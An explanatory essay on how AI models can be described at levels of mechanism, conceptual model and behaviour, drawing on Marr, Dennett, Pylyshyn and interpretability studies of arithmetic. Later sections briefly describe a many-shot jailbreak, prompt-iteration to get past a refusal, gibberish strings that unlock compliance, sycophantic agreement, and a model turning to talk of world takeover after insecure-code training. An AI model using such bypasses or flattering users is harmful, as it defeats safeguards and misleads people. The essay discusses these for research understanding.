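# Levels of description of AI models, and what behaviour reveals about their internal structure

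## What can and cannot be seen in an AI model

A level of description is one way of describing a system, with its own vocabulary, questions and standards of success. Three levels matter most for an AI model. Researchers can describe its mechanism, the organised internal parts and operations that produce what it does. They can describe it through a conceptual model, a simplified account of what kind of thing it is (such as a simulator or a character), which they use to explain and predict it. Or they can describe its behaviour, the outputs it gives to inputs. The neuroscientist David Marr and the philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed older and more famous schemes of this sort.

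Anyone who can use an AI model can observe its behaviour. People have to infer its mechanism and which conceptual model is right for it, and they disagree about how far to trust those inferences. Having the whole model on disk helps less than one might expect.

### How a language model produces text

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example "so long and thanks for", after which its example model assigns "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To generate text, the software picks either the most likely candidate or a random one, with more likely candidates picked more often. It then adds the chosen candidate to the text and repeats the computation on the longer text.

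The computation starts by cutting the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, each with an index number. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) reports that Meta's Llama 3.1 8B has a single token for every whole number from 0 to 999. Nothing in Llama's input therefore shows that 36 is written with a 3 and a 6. Google's Gemma, by contrast, splits numbers into separate digits, according to *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025).

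A table next replaces each token with a list of numbers, perhaps a thousand long, and these lists pass through a stack of layers. In each layer an attention part moves information from one token's position to another's, and a part with the name multilayer perceptron, or MLP, transforms the information at a single position. Both add their results to the list that was already there. After layer $l$ the list at a given position is therefore

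$$h^{l} = h^{l-1} + a^{l} + m^{l}$$

where $a^l$ is the contribution of attention and $m^l$ that of the MLP. These running lists, together with every other number that the network computes while it processes an input, are its activations. From the list at the last position the network computes a score for each token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities.

The weights are the numbers by which the network multiplies its inputs and intermediate values, and they determine what it computes. Large models have billions of them, sometimes trillions. Nobody chooses their values, which start out random and are adjusted in training. The network is given a stretch of text, its probabilities are compared with the token that actually came next, and the weights are changed to make that token slightly more likely. Training repeats this trillions of times, according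 to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*. Later rounds use instructions with good responses, pairs of answers that people or other models have ranked, and problems whose answers a program can check. Martin Wattenberg, a Harvard researcher quoted in the article, compares the process to growing a tomato plant, which a gardener can water and weed around without being able to explain how it works.

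A model's weights stay the same while people use it, but its activations are specific to each input. Teaching a chatbot a new card game in conversation changes only the activations, so the learning does not last beyond that conversation. Jurafsky and Martin point out that this is true of all learning from prompts.

### One sum, described three times

A competent language model given 36 + 59 outputs 95. A behavioural description covers only such inputs and outputs, but it can be more or less detailed. Kantamneni and Tegmark gave three models all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. Llama 3.1 8B got 98.0% of them right, and the older GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B got 80.5% and 77.2%. These figures measure only the chosen answers. A finer description would record the full output probabilities, which can differ even when the answers agree. For example, one model might give 95 a probability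 of 0.99 and another might give it 0.40, with 94 and 96 close behind, and both would choose 95. Both descriptions treat the network as what Jurafsky and Martin call a black box, with tokens going in and a distribution over tokens coming out. Such a description succeeds if it predicts the outputs for inputs nobody has tried yet.

A conceptual model of the same system might be "an assistant that learned arithmetic the way a schoolchild does". This predicts both the answer, 95, and the reply when someone asks for the working. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic gave the sum to Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's small models from October 2024, and then asked how it had got the answer (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025). It replied that it had added the ones, "carried the 1", and added the tens. A rival conceptual model, "a system that continues text the way people would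 have written it", predicts the same reply, because people mostly explain addition that way. The two accounts differ on whether the reply describes anything that happened inside the system.

The model's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 seems not to describe the mechanism it used. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) traced the computation through the same model and found that it splits the problem between parallel routes. One route estimates that a number near 36 plus a number near 60 is near 92. Another looks up the last digit of the sum, which is 5 when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. The model combines these results to get 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. No step on the traced routes carries a 1 into the tens column. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to add and to explain addition through separate processes, and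 that its explanations come from learning to simulate those in its training data.

The schoolchild account was right about the model's answer and explanation but wrong about how the model worked out the answer. Whether that makes it a bad conceptual model depends on what it is used for.

### Access and tools

Black-box access means being able only to choose a model's inputs and see its outputs. Internal access means being able to read the weights and activations, and usually to change them. Auditors call the fullest form white-box access, which *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) defines as including the ability to train the model further. They call anything in between grey-box, but papers use that term differently. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) counts a model's sampling probabilities as grey-box. *AI Forensics Across White-,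 Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses the term for the logs, system prompts and tool records that a company holds when it deploys somebody else's model. A claim about what black-box evidence can establish is therefore incomplete unless its author says whether the outputs include probabilities.

Outsiders' access to a model depends largely on whether its developer publishes the weights. If it does, anyone with the necessary hardware can examine the model's internals. Otherwise, outsiders can use the model only through a chat window or programming interface. A regulator investigating an accident typically has this black-box access and needs the developer's cooperation to examine the internals.

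Researchers with access to a model's internals use the word "feature" for a pattern in the activations that they take to stand for something. The lookup pattern for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" is a feature. Lindsey and colleagues found it active in a good deal of text that contains no visible sum, such as a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding 36 to 1959 gives that volume's year, 1995, so the year's last digit comes from adding 6 and 9.

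A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property off a model's activations. In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024), probes on Llama 3 8B recovered all the digits of a number with 91% accuracy, even though models of this kind typically take in a multi-digit number as a single token. Probes for the number as a whole succeeded less than 1% of the time. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, probes at the equals sign of a three-digit problem could read both the digits the model was about to output and the digits of the correct result.

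A probe shows that information can be read from a network's activations, but the network may not use it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, therefore treats probing as descriptive until someone uses the result to change the activations.

A circuit is a part of a network that researchers identify as carrying out a particular task. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues traced a circuit in which features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". They also found a parallel path that skips the Texas features.

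They tested such claims with interventions, which are deliberate changes to an internal state made to see how the output changes. They suppressed the Texas features and switched on features for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". Interventions on the sum gave less tidy results. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the feature for "ends in 6", the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 and kept the rough size. By the same reasoning, it should have answered 92 when they suppressed "ends in 9", but it answered 91. They themselves warn against reading too much into such number patterns. Suppressing "ends in 6" left the rough-size route mostly intact while the last-digit route collapsed, which is decent evidence that the routes are separate. It is weaker evidence for any explanation of how the model handles the digits when one is missing.

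### A complete record without labels

Suppose someone with internal access records all 8 billion of Llama's weights and every activation in every layer as it outputs 95. The record is complete enough that anyone with a computer could reproduce the output from it. It might contain an entry such as "layer 14, last position, coordinate 2,041: 0.37", but no entry would describe the algorithm as "find the rough size, then the last digit", and none would be labelled "belief" or "goal". Quanta Magazine remarks that neuroscientists would envy such data, and yet "all these numbers don't add up to an explanation".

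People wrote the labels, such as "ends in 6 plus ends in 9". Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic trained a second network to imitate the MLPs of Claude 3.5 Haiku, using 30 million units of which only a few are active at a time. They then looked at the inputs that activate each unit and wrote a description. Because the second network imitates the original imperfectly, they treat the circuits they trace in it as hypotheses about the original. They estimate that the method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

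Kantamneni and Tegmark also started from activations but described what they found in different terms. In GPT-J, Pythia and Llama, they describe each number as a point on a kind of helix, which combines a straight line with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100, and addition as turning dials. The evidence for this is good. They gave GPT-J a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced the activations at that number's position with those the helix formula predicts for the right number. At the best layer, the score of the right answer rose by 7.21 on average, compared with 8.34 when they pasted in the real activations.

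Ameisen and colleagues regard the two accounts as complementary, though some of their own features, such as one for numbers that begin with 95, are hard to describe in terms of circles. Since the teams studied different models, the accounts may not conflict. But a record of activations does not determine whether researchers should describe it in terms of helices or lookup tables. Barez and colleagues also caution that even when a pattern represents a concept and changing it steers the output, it may be only one of several such patterns for that concept.

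Algorithms, beliefs and goals in an AI model are partly unobservable. An electron is unobservable because it is too small to see, whereas people can know every number in a neural network and still have to infer how it is organised. Realists and instrumentalists in the philosophy of science disagree about whether the success of such an inference is a reason to believe that what it describes exists, or only a reason to keep using it as a tool.

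### Identifiability

Statisticians call a hidden structure identifiable when the permitted evidence is compatible with only one such structure, apart from stated trivial differences. If the evidence fits several incompatible accounts, the structure is underdetermined.

In the simplest case, an observer knows only that two hidden non-negative whole numbers add up to 95. The numbers could be 36 and 59, 0 and 95, or 94 and 1. In all, 96 ordered pairs fit, and studying the sum further cannot narrow them down, so the pair is not identifiable from the sum.

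If the observer also learns that the product of the two numbers is 2,124, they must be 36 and 59, but the observer still can't tell which came first. Whether the pair counts as identifiable depends on whether the order matters. Neural networks have a similar harmless ambiguity, because swapping two units in a layer, along with all their connections, leaves every output the same.

Background assumptions can let an observer infer more from the same evidence. Suppose an observer sees only the sum of two whole numbers and knows that neither exceeds 99. That limit doesn't help if the sum is 95, but if the sum is 198, both numbers must be 99. Similarly, a proof that a network's behaviour reveals its weights may hold only for networks of a certain form, and it may require the full output probabilities, whereas a user sees only the chosen answers.

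Some interventions also help. An observer who knows only that two numbers sum to 95, but can change the first one, learns nothing about the pair by adding 1 to it, since the sum becomes 96 whatever the numbers were. Doubling the first number raises the sum by that number's original value, so if the sum goes from 95 to 131, the first number was 36.

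## Proposed hierarchies of levels

Marr's scheme lists the questions that a full explanation of a system has to answer, whereas Dennett's lists strategies for predicting what the system will do next. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn drew a related distinction between two ways one system can match another. These schemes correspond too poorly to be treated as a single hierarchy running from behaviour down to machinery, and the mismatches are easier to see in language models.

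### Marr's three levels

Marr (1982) explained his levels with the cash register at a supermarket checkout. The computational level covers what the register does and why, but not how it computes, so the name is unfortunate. The register adds because of what people expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing, the order of the goods should not matter, splitting them into two piles should not change the total, and returning an item should cancel its price. These rules do not quite define addition, although Marr wrote that they do. A register that started again from zero at 100 dollars would satisfy all four and charge 19 dollars for goods worth 119. A further rule, that adding an item with a price always raises the bill, would exclude that register. Marr's method is still clear. It is to find out what the task demands and then work out which function meets those demands.

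For addition, the algorithmic level covers a representation for the numbers and a procedure that works on it. With decimal numerals, the procedure can be the one taught in school, adding the last digits first and carrying. The choice of representation matters because each one makes some information easy to extract and the rest harder. Thirty-seven is 37 in decimal, 100101 in binary and XXXVII in Roman numerals. It is easy to see whether a number is a power of 10 in decimal and whether it is a power of 2 in binary, while multiplication is hard in Roman numerals.

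The implementation level covers how an algorithm is physically carried out. A child who adds from right to left may be following the same algorithm as a cash register, which uses wires and transistors. Marr's other example was a computer that plays noughts and crosses without ever losing, which W. D. Hillis and B. Silverman built from Tinkertoys, a children's construction set.

Marr described the levels as "coupled, but only loosely". A few years earlier, in *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*, Marr and Poggio had counted four "nearly independent" levels, though they already held that the choice of algorithm depends on both the problem and the available mechanisms. Because the coupling is loose, some phenomena need an explanation at one particular level. The afterimage of a light bulb comes mainly from the eye's physical machinery. Part of the explanation for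 the Necker cube, a line drawing that seems to flip between two orientations, must lie in some network with two stable states, but Marr thought few people would accept an account that didn't mention the two cubes the drawing could represent.

Behaviour can also be evidence about the algorithm, because different algorithms tend to fail in different ways under difficult conditions. Marr and Poggio proposed an algorithm for stereo vision, the recovery of depth from the slightly different images in the two eyes. When experiments on human perception persuaded them that the brain does not use it, they replaced the algorithm but kept their theory of what the brain was computing.

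### The levels in a language model

*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) starts from the training objective, which is known exactly because people wrote it. For most of training, the objective is to predict the next token. This alone suggests that a model will do better when the right answer is a common piece of text, even in tasks where that should make no difference. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, behaved as predicted. When it counted the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 and 17% if the answer was 29, presumably because people write "30" more often. When it decoded a simple cipher, it scored 51% on messages that were likely sentences and 13% on unlikely strings of words. GPT-4 is long out of date, but the example shows that a claim at the computational level can predict behaviour.

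Ku and colleagues borrow methods from psychology to study the algorithmic level. For example, researchers asked GPT-3 how similar pairs of musical notes are. Its ratings fell as the notes got further apart but rose again at an octave, as people's ratings do, and a helix fits that pattern best. Such ratings are indirect evidence about representation, and collecting them requires only black-box access. Ku and colleagues place the network's weights and units at the implementation level.

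*An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues, 2024) uses four levels and illustrates them with a model that completes "The capital of France is". At the computational level, the input is a subject and a relation with the third place empty, $(S, R, \bot)$, and the output is a complete triple $(S, R, A)$ that belongs to a given set of facts. At the algorithmic level, the model might raise the scores of everything associated with France, with capitals, and with the two together, then combine the scores and pick the highest. The third level describes primitives, the basic operations that the algorithm uses. One possible primitive is a key-value memory, in which a "key" detects a pattern in the input and a paired "value" adds the associated information. At the implementation level, MLP and attention layers can both implement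 such a memory.

The philosopher Eleni Angelou also applies Marr's levels to language models, but she puts hardware (processors, memory chips and hard disks) at the implementation level. She considers the trained network an algorithm and places both it and its circuits at the algorithmic level, whereas Ku and colleagues list circuits under implementation. Two researchers could therefore agree on every detail of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 and still disagree about which level they had described.

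Moving Llama's weights to another manufacturer's chips changes the implementation in Angelou's sense but not in Ku's. Training a second Llama on the same chips from a different random start changes it only in Ku's sense.

Marr's wording favours Angelou, since he asked how an algorithm can be "realized physically". Later definitions are looser. Hamrick and Mohamed's *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning* (2020) allows implementation "either physically or in software", and Davies and Khakzar's *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) also allows a software medium. Hardware still matters, because processors store a number like 1/3 only approximately and, as Angelou points out, the rounding errors can build up. But changing the chips usually has little effect on what a model does, whereas changing the weights can alter its behaviour in any way. For explaining a model's answers,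 it therefore seems more useful to treat the weights as the implementation level and the chips as a further level underneath. The mechanism then covers both the algorithm and the weights and units that carry it out.

A second ambiguity is which process the levels apply to. Davies and Khakzar point out that Hamrick and Mohamed applied them to learning, so for a network learning which actions earn the most reward, the algorithmic level was the training algorithm. That leaves open what the finished network does. Davies and Khakzar argue that applying the levels to the finished network is trivial until someone has interpreted it, because the representations are just its lists of numbers and the algorithm is the whole computation from input to output.

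### Dennett's three stances

*Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) describes three stances a chess player could take to predict a computer opponent's next move. From the physical stance, the player would use the machine's physical state and the laws of nature to trace the effects of the input through the hardware until it produced a move. This would work in principle but take far too long. From the design stance, the player would divide the system into functional parts and assume that each part does its job. A player who knows the program could then predict the move by following its instructions, without knowing what the parts are made of. From the intentional stance, the player would treat the computer as a rational agent and work out the best move given its goals, the rules and the information it has.

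Each stance saves work by assuming more, and its predictions can fail when those assumptions are false. Predictions from the design stance fail when a part breaks down, which we can foresee only from the physical stance. Predictions from the intentional stance also fail when every part works but a weakness in the design makes the program miss the best move. Dennett thought the best chess programs of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance, so a human opponent's best hope of predicting their moves was the intentional stance.

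Dennett called the choice of stance pragmatic. The same person can take the intentional stance when playing against a chess computer, the design stance when improving its program and the physical stance when repairing the machine. In Marr's scheme, by contrast, a complete explanation must cover every level. Marr's computational level also differs from the intentional stance. He used it to explain why a cash register adds, without attributing desires to the machine.

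Dennett's stances are also harder to rank than they seem. *The Design Stance and Its Artefacts* (Vermaas, Carrara et al., 2010) finds that Dennett used "design stance" in two ways. Sometimes it means assigning functions to parts, whatever anyone intended, as when someone buys an old iron to use as a doorstop. Elsewhere it assumes a designer with reasons, even for animals, whose designer he called Mother Nature. The paper therefore splits it into a teleological design stance, which assumes only purposes and functions, and an intentional designer stance, which adds a rational agent who chose them. The intentional designer stance can't rank below the intentional stance, because it assumes more. Neural networks fit neither version of the design stance easily, because people chose the training objective but not what the individual parts would do.

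### A sycophantic chatbot

A sycophantic model agrees with its users whether or not they are right. Suppose a user wrongly writes that 36 + 59 is 85 and asks a chatbot to confirm it, and the chatbot agrees. Angelou uses sycophancy to show how two stances explain the same behaviour. From the intentional stance, the model recognises what the user thinks, infers that the user would like agreement, and agrees to keep the conversation pleasant. From the design stance, the cause is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. If people tend to rate agreement highly, training favours answers that please them over answers that are true.

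The intentional explanation is useful to a user, who can try asking for the sum without giving an opinion first, and the training explanation is useful to a developer, who can change the ratings. Angelou thinks that with language models one often has to switch between the stances or mix them.

An earlier essay, *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition* (Angelou, 2024), ranked the intentional stance first for language models, mainly because their outputs had become hard to tell from a person's and because knowing about graphics cards and layers hardly helps anyone write a prompt. One reader replied that people already use different intentional stances for thermostats and for humans, with different predictions, so deciding to take "the" intentional stance towards a language model settles little. That seems right for the chatbot, because "it wants to please" predicts that the model will agree to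 85, but not whether it would agree to 950.

The story about training has a different weakness. Dennett's design stance divides a system into functional parts, but this story includes none and instead explains how the sycophancy came about. It looks more like the intentional designer stance, except that the designers presumably did not intend the result.

An account of the mechanism would have to explain what happens between the prompt and the answer. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) drew up such questions for deception, and they apply here with small changes. How does the model represent what is true, and how does it represent what the user believes? How do those representations combine to determine the output? Are they in particular layers and units, or spread through the network? Vilas and colleagues warn that finding a part that affects the behaviour does not by itself explain the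 behaviour, because one still has to say what the part does and in what order things happen. They cite a study of factual recall which found that knowing where a model stored a fact did not show researchers where to edit it.

At least two mechanisms are possible in the chatbot. The network might work out 95 and then override it with the user's number, or the user's number might disturb the addition so that the network never gets to 95. The two would look the same in the conversation. A probe could help to tell them apart, because probes have recovered the correct result of a sum even when a model was about to output a wrong one. If someone could find the representation of the user's number, suppressing it would help too. The mechanism bears on which intentional description is better, because overriding a correct sum resembles flattery, while never reaching it resembles being misled.

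### Weak and strong equivalence

*Process-Constituted Intelligence* (Richardson, Varlet and colleagues, 2026) describes Pylyshyn's distinction between weak and strong equivalence. Two systems are weakly equivalent when they compute the same input-output function. They are strongly equivalent when they also use the same algorithm on the same functional architecture, meaning the same basic operations. In Marr's terms, weakly equivalent systems match at the computational level, and strongly equivalent systems also match at the algorithmic level.

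A cash register and a child who never makes mistakes are weakly equivalent as adders, and if both carry digits from right to left they may be close to strongly equivalent. Claude 3.5 Haiku uses a different algorithm from either, with separate routes for the sum's rough size and its last digit. Llama 3.1 8B is not even weakly equivalent to the register, because it got some sums wrong. Whether two models are equivalent also depends on whether their outputs are taken to be chosen answers or full probabilities, since they can choose the same answers but assign different probabilities.

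The range of inputs matters just as much. Centaur is a language model fine-tuned on more than ten million human choices from 160 psychology experiments. It predicted people's behaviour on new tasks better than models built for those tasks. Richardson and colleagues count it as at most weakly equivalent to human cognition. It often still fitted people's choices when researchers removed the task instructions or made them misleading, which suggests that it was not using the instructions' meaning. Slight changes of wording could also break the match. If the match fails on such inputs, even "weakly equivalent" is generous unless the claim is limited to the kinds of input on which the match holds.

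Linguists have had much the same argument. Critics of using language models to study human language object that a match at the computational level is not enough to draw conclusions about the lower levels. In reply, *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) accepts that the differences matter, but points to unexpected similarities between theories of human working memory and the transformer, the type of network behind these models. This is the right kind of evidence because it concerns the architecture and not just the outputs.

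Richardson and colleagues think Pylyshyn's standard of strong equivalence is too strict for comparing a brain with a transformer. They propose a middle grade, which requires two processes to match on seven features, such as trial and revision or returning to the same material over time. They call this grade "strong" and rename Pylyshyn's standard "hard". Their features are coarser than an algorithm, so two systems could share all seven and still work quite differently inside.

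### How independent the levels are

Multiple realizability means that many different lower-level processes can realise one and the same higher-level process. Carrying digits, combining a rough size with a last digit and turning dials on a helix are all ways to add. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on assessing consciousness in AI, makes the idea exact by treating each of Marr's levels as a set of possible states, with maps between them:

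$$S_{\text{impl}} \xrightarrow{\;g\;} S_{\text{alg}} \xrightarrow{\;h\;} S_{\text{comp}}$$

Both maps are many-to-one. Given $g$ and $h$, two systems in the same implementation state must also be in the same algorithmic and computational states, but the reverse does not hold. Addition is also many-to-one, since many pairs of numbers have the same sum.

The main argument for treating the levels as partly independent is that someone can establish that a system adds, and explain why adding is the right thing for it to do, before knowing anything about how it adds. But they can't infer the algorithm from the fact that the system adds.

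The argument supports only partial independence between levels. Even if many algorithms compute a function, the available materials may rule some out or make them slow. Marr noted that a brain has around ten thousand times as many connections as nerve cells, while a conventional computer has about as many connections as logic gates, so parallel algorithms are better suited to brains. A researcher must also choose the maps $g$ and $h$, which a record of a network's weights and activations does not specify.

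Angelou objects that Marr's levels are leaky abstractions, a programming term for abstractions that fail to hide the details they are supposed to hide. In her view, Marr's scheme has no strict boundaries between the levels, gives none of them priority, and does not let anyone infer directly how one level emerges from another or reduces to it.

Her point about boundaries has good support. She and Ku's team disagree about which level circuits belong to, and Ku and colleagues accept that neural networks blur the line between algorithm and implementation. The study of reading shows a similar problem between the computational and algorithmic levels. Surprisal theory links the difficulty of a word to how improbable it is in its context, and its supporters can present it as a purely computational theory that makes no claims about mental procedures. But researchers take the probabilities from a particular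 language model, often the one that best fits human data. *surprisal is Not a Theory* (2026) objects that in choosing a model they have already chosen an algorithm, and that they should understand how it works before using it, even for a computational theory.

Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) argue in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis* for keeping all three levels because each supplies something the others lack. Their example for the computational level is a brainstem network that converts signals about eye velocity into signals about eye position, which is mathematical integration. A perfect wiring diagram would show how the network integrates, but not why integrating is more useful there than, say, multiplying. Integrating is useful because of a fact outside the network, which is that the distance an eye travels is the integral of its velocity.

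One argument for the algorithmic level is that some patterns of organisation work in many materials. For example, two elements that inhibit each other can form a switch, which needs a strong input to turn on and stays on until the input falls well below that strength. Biologists found this arrangement in gene regulation, and it produces the same behaviour over a broad range of conditions, whatever the two elements are. Someone who looked only at the molecules in one cell would miss what that cell has in common with other switches. The implementation still matters, because not every set of parts meets the conditions the pattern needs.

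Bechtel and Shagrir also hold that findings at each level constrain the search at the others, so they can accept most of what Angelou describes. Leaks are a good reason not to study one level in isolation, but they don't justify giving up the distinction, since "why does it add?" and "how does it add?" remain different questions even when the answers affect each other. Angelou draws a similar conclusion and keeps the scheme as the most useful one available. She counts the lack of a ranking among the leaks, but it looks more like an argument for using all three levels.

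None of these schemes treats mechanism, conceptual model and behaviour as three separate levels. Marr's has no level for conceptual models, and Dennett's stances are ways of predicting behaviour rather than descriptions of it.

| Level, stance or relation | Nearest match | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Marr: computational | Behaviour | It also covers why the function suits the task, which no list of outputs contains |
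| Marr: algorithmic | Mechanism | Behaviour can be evidence for it too, through patterns of error |
| Marr: implementation | Mechanism | The match holds for weights and units; chips lie a level below |
| Dennett: physical stance | Mechanism | It uses physical states and laws, without dividing the system into working parts |
| Dennett: design stance | Mechanism | The match holds only if the account names functional parts; a story about training does not |
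| Dennett: intentional stance | Conceptual model | Some conceptual models, such as the simulator, need not describe a rational agent |
| Pylyshyn: weak equivalence | Behaviour | It compares two systems, and depends on which inputs and outputs count |
| Pylyshyn: strong equivalence | Mechanism | It compares two systems, and leaves their physical make-up open |

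## Conceptual models of what a language model is

People who work with language models constantly rely on conceptual models of them, and three of these have been worked out in some detail. In 2022 the pseudonymous writer janus described a language model as a simulator. In 2024 the alignment researcher Jan Kulveit divided it into three layers, and in 2026 a team at Anthropic compared it to an author with one main character. The three overlap a good deal and differ mostly over what happens when a developer trains a model to behave better.

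### The simulator account

Astral Codex Ten's *Janus Simulators* dates janus's account to September 2022, just before ChatGPT was released. janus was describing base models, which are networks trained only to predict text. Earlier writers on AI safety had mostly expected an advanced AI to be an agent that pursues goals, an oracle that answers questions or a genie that carries out commands. janus thought GPT-3 was none of these, although a suitable prompt could make it act like any of them.

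janus compares a language model to the laws of physics. When a student fails an exam, the laws of physics govern every stroke of the pen, but we attribute the failure to the student. On this view, the network is a rule for continuing a text, and the people and processes that appear in the text are its simulacra. Knowledge and goals belong to the simulacra. The question of whether GPT-3 is an agent is therefore muddled, because some of its simulacra are agents but the rule that produces them is not.

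On this account, a model's ability should depend heavily on the prompt, so a poor score under one prompt is weak evidence of how the model would do under another. A base model should continue a villain's speech as readily as a hero's. Unlike an agent that wanted to predict text well, it should not steer stories towards predictable endings or try to avoid being switched off. janus expected this because, during this kind of training, the network's output never affects what it has to predict next. A base model that steered stories this way, or showed the same preferences under every prompt, would be evidence against the account.

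The word "simulator" can mislead. A complete simulation of the people who wrote a text would predict the text perfectly, but it would take an absurd amount of computation, and nobody thinks GPT-3 works that way. The simulator account is therefore safer as a claim about how a model's outputs develop than as a claim about the mechanism that produces them.

### Kulveit's three layers

Kulveit was writing about assistants such as Claude, which developers train to have a particular character and which did not exist when janus wrote. The surface layer in his model consists of stock phrases that certain words trigger by reflex, much as people say "you too" to a waiter who wishes them a good meal. The character layer below it is a lasting pattern that makes some replies far more probable than others. Kulveit compares it to Gandalf, who is very unlikely to end *The Lord of the Rings* by urging Gondor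 to industrialise. The predictive ground, at the bottom, is the machinery that predicts text of every kind. It supplies the system's abilities and models the user as well as the character.

Kulveit objects to the common view that his character and ground layers are the same as janus's simulacrum and simulator. For janus, a character lasts as long as the text that prompts it, whereas Kulveit thinks training has encoded Claude's character in the weights. He also treats the ground layer as part of a mind, while janus compares the simulator to the laws of physics.

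One reader replied that a character running on top of the predictive ground can't conflict with it, any more than a program can conflict with the computer that runs it. This is a fair complaint about the word "conflict", but two learned tendencies can still favour different next tokens even if one network computes both. In Kulveit's main example, a many-shot jailbreak, a user pastes in a very long invented dialogue in which an assistant answers one harmful question after another, then adds a real one. Claude would normally refuse, but after enough examples the pattern in the text outweighs the trained character.

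Kulveit's layers lead to predictions that janus's account lacks. Stiff, cautious phrases should fade once a conversation has established its context, because the character overrides the reflex that produces them. Shifts between layers should be visible, as when a model writes a vivid story about a machine that wakes up, then turns guarded when the user asks about the model's own nature. A test of what the Claude character knows about its situation should give only a lower bound on what the ground layer could support in another character. It would be evidence against Kulveit's account if the layers never changed independently, for instance if retraining the stock phrases always changed the considered replies by the same amount.

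### Inferring hidden variables from conversation

Kulveit calls his model phenomenological, meaning that it describes how the system comes across in long use. He considers it closer to psychology than to neuroscience and uses human terms where he finds them helpful. He also warns that the description may bring about what it describes, because a text predictor tends to produce text that fits three layers when the conversation assumes them. This effect could have influenced his own account, which a Claude model helped him write.

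In *Studying The Alien Mind*, Feuillade--Montixi (2023) uses the term LLM psychology for research that starts from a model's behaviour, proposes hidden variables that would explain its patterns, and then tests them. Suppose a chat model refuses to explain how to start a car without the key. The researcher tries different prompts until one works, then changes parts of it to see what made it work, for example by setting the scene somewhere less remote, making the writer calmer or shortening the text. If prompts with realistic emergencies succeed more often, the hidden variable may be how genuine the emergency appears to the model. A larger experiment can then vary this while keeping everything else constant.

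Researchers can control experiments on language models more tightly than animal psychologists can control theirs. They can replay a conversation with one word changed, without the first attempt affecting the second. With saved copies from different stages of training, they can also see when a behaviour appeared. Researchers with only black-box access have less control, because the company may change the weights without telling them.

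An explanation of a model's behaviour can fit everything seen so far and still be wrong. Asterisk's *Are We Smart Enough to Know How Smart AIs Are* describes the horse Clever Hans, whose owner sincerely believed in his abilities. An investigation found that Hans got his answers from the face and posture of whoever was asking. Many psychologists then followed John Watson's 1913 call to study only outward behaviour. LLM psychologists still explain behaviour with hidden variables, but try to design better tests. Feuillade--Montixi's example of a bad test is asking a chatbot whether it agrees with a list of opinions. The answers may depend on what the questions lead the model to expect, and a different prompt can produce a different personality, which is a reason to doubt that the model has a single character.

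### The persona selection model

Anthropic's account relies more on training experiments than on conversation. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) start from much the same picture as janus and do not claim it as original. Pre-training, the first phase, in which a network learns to predict text, teaches it to simulate many personas, including real people, fictional characters and AIs. Post-training, which is all later training, selects and refines one persona, the Assistant. On this view, one can predict what a chatbot will do by asking what the Assistant would do, so the intentional stance suits the character even if it does not suit the network.

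*The Persona Selection Model* describes post-training as a way of updating on evidence. Let $h$ be a hypothesis about the Assistant, such as "it is malicious". Training on an input $x$ with an output $y$ then changes the weight of $h$ roughly as Bayes' rule would:

$$P(h \mid x, y) \propto P(y \mid x, h)\,P(h)$$

Suppose, for illustration, that the odds are 99 to 1 that the Assistant is decent rather than malicious. Suppose also that a decent programmer slips a security hole into a user's code once in a thousand times, and a malicious one does it half the time. After a single training example with such a hole, the odds of decent to malicious become $99 \times 0.001$ to $1 \times 0.5$, which raises the probability of malice from 1% to about 83%. If the user had asked for insecure code, both programmers would have supplied it, and the odds would hardly have changed.

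Real models behave surprisingly like this. Researchers trained a model to write insecure code without being asked, and it began to talk about harming people and taking over the world. This broad change did not appear when they used the same code with prompts that requested it. A model trained to use archaic names for birds answered unrelated questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century and said the United States had 38 states. Neither janus nor Kulveit offers a rule for how far a lesson will spread, but Marks and colleagues say it spreads to whatever else the sort of character who gives the trained answers would do.

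It is harder to say what would refute the view that a language model is like an author and the Assistant is a character it writes. Chatbots have claimed that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, and one Claude model, asked whether 3 + 5 is 8, answered "no" and then corrected itself. Meaningless-looking strings of characters can also make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse. People and characters in novels don't behave this way. Marks and colleagues attribute such behaviour to the model portraying the Assistant badly, since an author who thinks water boils at 50°C can't write a character who knows better. That is plausible for simple mistakes, but the same explanation could be given for almost any behaviour. It would count strongly against their account if the Assistant's words regularly served some purpose other than portraying the Assistant, as if a novelist had hidden coded messages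 in the dialogue.

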